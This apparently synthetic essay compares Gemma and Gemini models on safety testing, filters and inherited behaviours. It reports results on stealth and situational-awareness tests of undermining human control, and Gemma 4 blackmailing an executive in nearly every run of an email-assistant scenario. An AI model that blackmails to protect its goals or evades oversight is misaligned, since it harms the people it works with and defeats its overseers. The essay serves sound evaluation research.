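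The Gemma Team ran a smaller set of safety evaluations for Gemma 3. Because Gemma 3 was better at science than Gemma 2, the team used multiple-choice questions to test its knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and judged that knowledge to be low. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemma 3 27B scored 42.4, up from 34.3 for Gemma 2 27B.

Gemma 4 31B scores 84.3. If an eight-point rise justified testing Gemma 3's knowledge of weapons, a 42-point rise would seem to justify testing Gemma 4's even more. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* refers to the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on severe risks, but reports no such test. Google may have run one without publishing it, or relied on its tests of Gemini.

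Google has tested Gemini much more thoroughly than Gemma. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without suitable safeguards. Google also sets lower alert thresholds to get some warning before a model reaches those levels. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels, but it did reach the alert threshold for helping people carry out serious cyberattacks. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

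Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 74 of the 76 easier hacking challenges, 11 of Google's own 13, and 6 of 12 at the level of an experienced security professional. Google counted a challenge as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, so small differences from Gemma 2's scores mean little, but the gap between Gemma 2's 34 and Gemini's 74 on the easier challenges is too large for the method to explain. Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave detailed and sometimes usable technical answers about weapons, but these did not consistently get anyone past the main obstacles.

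Google also tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could undermine human control. The model succeeded in 2 of 5 tests of stealth (acting without being noticed) and 2 of 11 tests of situational awareness (understanding and using its own situation). Google continued this testing in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. None of the Gemma reports covers either ability, although both are among the abilities that most worry alignment researchers.

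### When a test of Gemini covers Gemma

The Gemma Team justified its shorter tests with the heuristic that testing a more capable model often covers less capable ones. The reasoning is easier to examine with some notation. Let $C(M)$ be the set of harmful tasks that model $M$ is able to carry out. The heuristic assumes that the more capable model can do everything the other can:

$$C(\text{Gemma}) \subseteq C(\text{Gemini})$$

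If Gemini can do every task that Gemma can, Google needs to test only Gemini for dangerous abilities. Under the same assumption, an outsider who has only Gemma can treat a dangerous ability in Gemma as evidence that Gemini has it too, but can't treat its absence in Gemma as evidence that Gemini lacks it.

The Gemma 2 results allow a rough test of the assumption. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the stronger model in general, did better at hacking and at the steps toward copying itself. Gemma did slightly better at recognizing security patches and at making people want to talk to it again. With about 100 participants, the five-point gap in wanting to talk again could easily be chance. But rapport probably depends more on a model's manner than on its intelligence, so a small model trained to be pleasant to talk to could be better at it than a large one. The assumption looks sound for hacking and weapons, where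 knowledge and reasoning limit a model, and less sound for persuasion.

It also has to hold for the models people will actually use. Google tests Gemini as it is, but anyone can train Gemma further on material of their choice. What matters is then the most capable version of Gemma that someone could afford to make:

$$C(\text{Gemma after further training}) \subseteq C(\text{Gemini as tested})$$

This is a much stronger claim. Further training can easily add specialist knowledge in a narrow field, which is why developers make medical versions of Gemma. The claim is more believable when the gap between the models is large, because a little training is unlikely to turn a model like Gemma 2 into one like Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap between Gemma 4 and the Gemini models of its time may be narrower in some fields, and the claim needs separate evidence in those fields.

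Gemini's results also give assurance about Gemma only if Gemini falls short of a critical level. In that case, Google has judged that Gemini lacks the dangerous ability, and this carries over to a weaker model. If a future Gemini reaches the level and Google releases it with filters and monitoring, its release gives no assurance about Gemma, which would have neither. The alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro on cyberattacks suggests that Gemini was already approaching a critical level in 2025. Once Gemini reaches one, Google would have to find out whether each new Gemma had reached it too.

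Refusals don't fit the heuristic. Whether a model explains how to fill a room with chlorine gas depends on its knowledge and its willingness, and training can change its willingness without changing its knowledge. A small model may therefore answer a question that a large model with the same knowledge always refuses. In Google's own tests, Gemma 2's safety ratings were about the same at all sizes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was more vulnerable than Flash to two kinds of hidden instruction and less vulnerable to another. The Gemma Team seems to accept this, because it measured Gemma 3's violation rate directly instead of inferring it from Gemini's.

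Google has also justified releasing Gemma with an argument that doesn't depend on Gemini. For each of the first three generations, it concluded that the release would have a negligible effect on overall risk because larger and more capable models were already available, and for Gemma 2 and 3 it cited open ones. The argument is reasonable for any single release, since someone who wants a dangerous open model will choose the strongest. But every developer except the one with the strongest model can use it, and together their releases make capable open models cheaper and easier to run.

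### Filters and monitoring

Google deploys Gemini with protections that Gemma lacks. When it introduced Gemini 1.0, it described safety filters that were on by default for developers, extra protection for users under 18, and channels for users to report problems. These protections can make up for failures in the model. For example, if a model answered 5% of harmful requests and a filter blocked 90% of those answers, users would see harmful answers to 0.5% of the requests. Without the filter, the model would have to answer a tenth as many harmful requests to achieve the same result.

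Google tests both families without filters, and outsiders can do the same with Gemma. This is harder with Gemini, but Google lets developers turn the filters down or off in AI Studio, its website for trying out models, and gave its outside testers the same option. AI Studio is therefore a good place to start comparing refusals in the two families.

Google offers Gemma's users tools for building their own protections. One is ShieldGemma 2, a 4B model based on Gemma 3 that labels images as dangerous, sexually explicit or violent. Responsible developers may well use it, but it won't stop someone with bad intentions, who can leave it out and also train Gemma not to refuse. When Google first released Gemma, it acknowledged that it couldn't prevent people from fine-tuning the model for harmful purposes.

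Monitoring is also weaker for Gemma. The Gemma Team writes that it had not yet received any reports of malicious use, but this is only mildly reassuring, because people run Gemma on their own machines and those who misuse it have no reason to tell Google. If Google discovers a new way to get harmful answers from Gemini, it can add a filter within days and retrain the model later. With Gemma, it can publish a corrected version, but anyone who downloaded the old one can keep using it.

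## Whether Gemma models behave like Gemini models

Outsiders can test whether Gemma and Gemini models behave alike, even without knowing how Google trained them. Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 shared at least one unusual behavior: both wrote as if they were in distress when a user kept telling them they were wrong. There is less evidence on Gemma 4 and Gemini 3, and it is more mixed.

### Google's own comparison

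In March 2025, the Gemma Team published Gemma 3's results beside those of four Gemini models. The table shows some of these results. HiddenMath is a second mathematics test, and the Arena ratings come from Chatbot Arena.

| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 89.0 | 77.9 | 86.5 | 90.9 | 91.8 |
| HiddenMath | 60.3 | 47.2 | 52.0 | 63.5 | 65.2 |
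| GPQA Diamond | 42.4 | 51.0 | 59.1 | 60.1 | 64.7 |
| SimpleQA | 10.0 | 8.6 | 24.9 | 29.9 | 44.3 |
| Arena | 1338 | – | 1302 | 1357 | 1380 |

The team described Gemma 3 27B as comparable to Gemini 1.5 Pro. That is fair on average, but Gemma scored higher in mathematics, 17 points lower in science and 15 points lower on factual questions. The gaps in Arena ratings are smaller than they look. By the standard formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Gemma's answer to 1.5 Pro's about 55% of the time, and 2.0 Pro's to Gemma's about 56%. Gemma's rating was preliminary, and voters saw an experimental version of 2.0 Pro.

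Similar scores are poor evidence of similar training. The models closest to Gemma 3 on that Arena list were Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, at 1336, and OpenAI's o1-preview, at 1335, but this is no reason to think Gemma and o1-preview were trained the same way. Models with the same score can also make different mistakes. Two models that each solve 89 problems out of 100 may fail on the same 11 or on entirely different ones.

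*Gemma 4 Technical Report* lacks even this comparison. Its main results tables compare the new models only with Gemma 3 27B. Its Arena table, dated 19 June 2026, lists leading open models and one closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Gemma 4 31B scores 1451, one point above Kimi K2.5 Thinking, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters. Arena also rates Gemini models, but readers can't combine ratings from different dates, because a model's rating can change even when its weights don't. Gemma 3 27B's rating, for example, had risen to 1366 by the date of this table.

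### Shared mistakes and shared style

Shared wrong answers are better evidence that two models are related than shared right answers, because a question usually has one right answer and several wrong ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, this happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices. In a second set of 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%.

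A shared developer increased agreement by only 6.6 percentage points in the first set and 2.2 in the second. Similar size and higher accuracy also increased agreement. In the second set, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models, six times the effect of a shared developer. If Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 made many of the same mistakes, the simplest explanation would be that both are accurate.

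More closely related models can agree much more often when they are wrong. A Llama model that handles images and the text-only Llama it was probably built on gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both missed. An older Google model and one from the company Writer did so on more than 99%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no stated connection between them. A useful test for Gemma would compare its agreement with a Gemini model to its agreement with equally accurate models of its own size. The researchers released their code and data, so anyone could run this test for the models they covered.

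Style is another clue, and file compression offers a way to measure it without deciding in advance which features matter. A compression program can store a repeated pattern once and reuse it, so two texts with a lot in common take less space together than apart. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, applied this idea to 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. They started from the normalized compression distance:

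$$\text{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}$$

$C$ is the compressed length. If one answer compresses to 1,000 bytes, another to 1,200 and the two together to 1,500, the distance is (1,500 − 1,000)/1,200, or 0.42. The researchers then scrambled the answers and removed the part of the distance that could be predicted from the scrambled text, so the remainder reflected the order of the characters and not just how often each appeared.

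Models that were close in compression distance tended to make the same mistakes on ten separate benchmarks. The chance-corrected rate of shared mistakes averaged 0.167 for the closest pairs and 0.086 for the most distant. Similarity of meaning didn't predict shared mistakes, since the rate was about 0.14 for both the most and least similar pairs. But the link between compression distance and shared mistakes is weak (a rank correlation of −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and meaning), so it can't establish how a single pair, such as Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3 Flash, is related.

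Gemini models seem to share a writing style. *FAID* (2025) compared texts by Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2.0 Flash and 2.0, using 500 research abstracts, and found nearly identical word and phrase frequencies. If a Gemini model wrote Gemma's training answers, Gemma should have some of that style. But abstracts leave little room for individuality, so a test would need to check whether Gemma matches Gemini more closely than other developers' models do. The test would also need repeating for each generation, because *LLM DNA* (2025), which built a family tree from models' responses, found that Gemma changed faster than Llama.

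*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a formal test of whether one model derives from another, which checks whether their next-token predictions are more alike than those of models known to be unrelated. Such tests are good for catching a relabeled copy. But Gemma isn't a fine-tuned Gemini, so a negative result wouldn't rule out that Gemma was trained with Gemini as its teacher. Lineage trees built this way also don't show which model derives from which unless the researcher already knows the ancestor, so they can't distinguish a model's teacher from another model trained by the same teacher.

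### Distress under repeated rejection

The most detailed behavioral comparison of Gemma and Gemini is of how they respond when a user keeps rejecting their answers. Users had already noticed that Gemini could react badly. BGR's *Gemini Has A Major Confidence Problem* describes a user who left Gemini working on a compiler and came back to messages including "I am a disgrace to my species."

*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) tested this on Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and models from five other families, including Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B, which are about the size of Gemma 3 27B. Each model gave 4,000 responses. Half came from impossible number puzzles followed by two rejections, such as "No, that's not right. Try again." The rest used ordinary questions, real user prompts, ruder rejections or longer conversations. A Claude model rated the strongest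 negative emotion in each response from 0 to 10, and scores of 5 or more counted as high frustration. When GPT-5 mini rescored 260 responses, 78% of its ratings were within a point of Claude's.

Gemma 27B reached high frustration in 35% of responses on average. In conversations with seven rejections, its mean frustration score rose from 1.5 to 5.5, and more than 70% of them ended in the high range. No model outside the Gemma and Gemini families exceeded 1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also tended to spiral into self-criticism, and Pro called its own performance "abysmal", but neither broke down into incoherent text as Gemma did.

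The two families also use similar words. Soligo and colleagues listed the 20 words most typical of each model's high-frustration responses to the puzzles. Gemma 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash share eight, including "struggling", "myself", "reset" and "breath". Gemma's list shares none with Claude's, Grok's or OLMo's. The lack of overlap with Claude is partly inevitable, because even the most frustrated 5% of Claude's responses are hardly frustrated and mostly contain arithmetic terms.

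In this respect, Gemma 3 27B is clearly closer to Gemini than to models of its size. It is less certain how much Gemma and Gemini differ. The researchers switched off visible reasoning, but Gemini 2.5 Pro may still have used hidden reasoning, which could have steadied its answers. There were also only 20 real user prompts, with 40 responses to each, so they cover a narrow range of situations.

The researchers then compared pre-trained and tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. A pre-trained model doesn't hold conversations, so they gave each model the opening of a response and scored how it continued. The openings came from frustrated Gemma responses, which Claude reworded to hide Gemma's style. When the opening was still neutral, tuned Gemma expressed high frustration in 6% of continuations, pre-trained Gemma in 2%, and tuned Qwen and OLMo in none. On ordinary questions, where the opening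 stopped just as the emotion began, OLMo had the highest rate of frustration among the pre-trained models, at 14%, compared with 8% for Gemma and 5% for Qwen. Pre-trained Gemma was therefore not unusual, but its post-training strengthened a tendency that the other two developers' post-training reduced.

### Gemma 4 and Gemini 3

Gemma 4 seems to show much less of this behavior. Dhoot and Shah (2026), in *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma*, ran a similar test and found that its expressed frustration still rose with each rejection, slightly more than in other models, but stayed far below Gemma 3's. They also replaced six of the model's earlier turns with more frustrated versions. Gemma 3's later replies stayed frustrated, while Gemma 4's became calmer. The results are informal, with no published sample sizes, and the researchers don't know what Google changed.

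Soligo and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains on preference pairs without a reward model, to reduce Gemma 3 27B's rate of high frustration from 35% to 0.3% with only 280 pairs. A training step that small could easily be part of one family's post-training and not the other's.

A version of Gemini 3 Flash that had been through SFT but not reinforcement learning still had the habit. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes three traits that set this version apart from other models. The model expresses negative emotion when users reject its answers, doubts that the year is really 2026, and blackmails someone in a contrived test. Google may have reduced any of these with reinforcement learning before release.

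Gemma 4 strongly shows the blackmail trait. In the test, the model works as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and can use this as blackmail to protect its goals. *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* (Conmy, 2026) found that Gemma 4 31B resorted to blackmail in about 100% of runs of one version of the scenario. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a larger model, did so in 7 of 150 runs. Google used its own modified version of the scenario, so its rates for Gemini aren't directly comparable.

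Conmy also asked several Gemma and Gemini 2.5 models to summarize 64 documents dated 2026, and none expressed doubt about the date. Three Gemini 3-series models, including Gemini 3 Flash, didn't either, so the test was probably too weak. More than a quarter of 64-prompt tests would miss a trait that appears 2% of the time.

| Trait | Gemma 4 | Gemini 3 | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress when rejected | Mild, far below Gemma 3 | Present in 3 Flash after SFT | Similar tests by different teams |
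| Blackmail | About 100% for 31B | Present in 3 Flash after SFT | Different versions of the scenario |
| Doubts about the date | Not established | Present in 3 Flash after SFT | Same-test check inconclusive |

Comparisons of Gemma and Gemini models on refusals, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or resistance to shutdown are harder to find, and Google's own safety results don't provide them. This is a serious limitation for alignment researchers, who care more about those behaviors than about how a model reacts to an impossible puzzle.

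### Why two families might share a trait

Chance is the easiest explanation to test. Two of the seven families in the distress study stood out, and both were Google's. Two families picked at random would both be Google's once in 21 times. But that figure overstates the evidence for a real connection, because the researchers chose the trait after other people had seen it in Gemini and the researchers themselves had seen it in Gemma. Anyone who searches through enough traits will find one that any two families share. The similar vocabulary makes pure coincidence less likely but doesn't rule it out.

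Shared pre-training data is a weak explanation for Gemma 3's frustration, because the pre-trained model was no more easily frustrated than its rivals. Something in Gemini's pre-training, however, may contribute to the negative emotion it expresses. When Google DeepMind fine-tuned a pre-trained Gemini 3 Flash on the data used for Olmo 3, it expressed more negative emotion than Olmo trained on the same data. The two experiments are hard to compare, since one had models continue half-written responses and the other tested models after fine-tuning.

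A teacher model's answers can carry such traits. Google's team trained the pre-trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of Olmo's prompts, with answers from different models. It acquired both the blackmail trait and the doubts about the date from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but neither from Olmo's original answers, which two Chinese models had written. Negative emotion, however, fell when the team switched to Olmo's prompts, and it made little difference which model wrote the answers. The team concluded that this trait probably depends on something particular to Gemini's own prompts.

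This fits what Gemma 4 does, since Gemini 3 models supplied some of its training data. If a model picks up blackmail from its teacher but mostly doesn't pick up distress, we would expect Gemma 4 to blackmail, and it could easily show no distress. With only two traits, the match may be chance, and a model can also blackmail in this scenario because it tends to role-play.

The same reasoning is less conclusive for Gemma 3. Conmy fine-tuned a pre-trained Qwen model on Gemma 3 27B's answers to 20,000 ordinary prompts, and the student became more prone to negative emotion, though much less so than Gemma. So training on a model's answers can pass on distress too, at least when the teacher shows a lot of it. Gemma 3's distress was more extreme than Gemini 2.5's, but it could still have come from Gemini. Gemma 3's teacher was probably an earlier Gemini model that the distress study didn't test, and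 a student can also show more of a behavior than its teacher, as Google's team found with blackmail.

The remaining explanation is a shared training recipe, such as common prompts or a reward model that favors apology. If raters for both families preferred answers that took full responsibility for a mistake, the models could learn to apologize too much. One apology would be harmless, but a model that apologizes more deeply after every rejection could end up expressing despair. Some readers of a post about the distress study, also titled *Gemma Needs Help*, offered a similar explanation, sycophancy. One of the researchers replied that the cause is hard to determine without the training details.

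Gemma 3's habit most likely came from post-training, through a Gemini teacher, shared prompts or rewards, or some mixture of these, but nobody outside Google can yet say which. The best guess for Gemma 4's blackmail is that it came from a Gemini teacher.

### A test that would separate the explanations

A better test would start with Gemma 4, because Google no longer offers Gemini 2.5 and nobody can rerun the distress study in full. The researchers would need the pre-trained and tuned versions of Gemma 4 31B, a Flash and a Pro model from the Gemini 3 generation, and models of about 30 billion parameters from as many other developers as possible. They should run the test soon, since Google could withdraw Gemini 3 too.

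The researchers would list the traits before testing any models, so that they couldn't pick ones already known to match. The list would include refusals of harmful and harmless requests, sycophancy, distress, blackmail and resistance to shutdown. Every model would get the same prompts and reasoning settings, and the researchers would turn off Gemini's filters as far as Google allows. To distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 1% with reasonable reliability, they would need about 280 independent responses per model. They would need many different prompts, because responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other.

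Let $d(M, F)$ be the average difference between model $M$'s rate of some behavior and the rates in a group of models $F$. The kinship score is then:

$$K(M) = d(M, \text{others}) - d(M, \text{Gemini})$$

A positive score means $M$ is closer to Gemini than to models of its own size. Suppose that tuned Gemma refuses 30% of borderline requests, Gemini refuses 25% and other models of Gemma's size refuse 10%. Tuned Gemma is 20 points from the other models and 5 from Gemini, so its score is 20 − 5, or 15. If pre-trained Gemma, given the same openings to continue, refuses 12%, its score is 2 − 13, or −11. Post-training would then have raised Gemma's score by 26 points. If Gemma's scores across the whole list averaged about zero, a single trait shared with Gemini would probably be a coincidence.

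Comparing Gemma with both Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro helps separate the effects of model family from those of model size. If Gemma behaved much more like Flash than like Pro, the researchers could check whether small and large Qwen models differ in the same way. If they did, size would be the more likely explanation.

These comparisons could show that Gemma is unusually close to Gemini, but not why. To explain the closeness, the researchers would have to train models themselves, as Google's team did. They could fine-tune a pre-trained Gemma model on one set of ordinary prompts, once with Gemini's answers and once with answers from another developer's model, and then do the same with a pre-trained OLMo model. The possible explanations for the closeness predict different results across these four fine-tuned models.

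| Explanation | Pre-trained Gemma | Gemma trained on another developer's answers | OLMo trained on Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-written answers | Little of the trait | Little of the trait | Trait appears |
| Shared pre-training | Trait already present | Trait remains | Little of the trait |
| Shared prompts or rewards | Little of the trait | Little of the trait | Little of the trait |

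Traits may have several causes, so the results could fall between these rows. A trait in pre-trained Gemma could have come from a teacher model used in pre-training rather than from shared documents.

Outsiders don't have Google's prompts or rewards, so they could also identify shared ones only by ruling out other explanations. Google could test this directly by training pre-trained Gemma with Gemini's reward model and, separately, with a different one. It could learn nearly as much, with far less work, by running the same tests on the Gemma 4 checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning.
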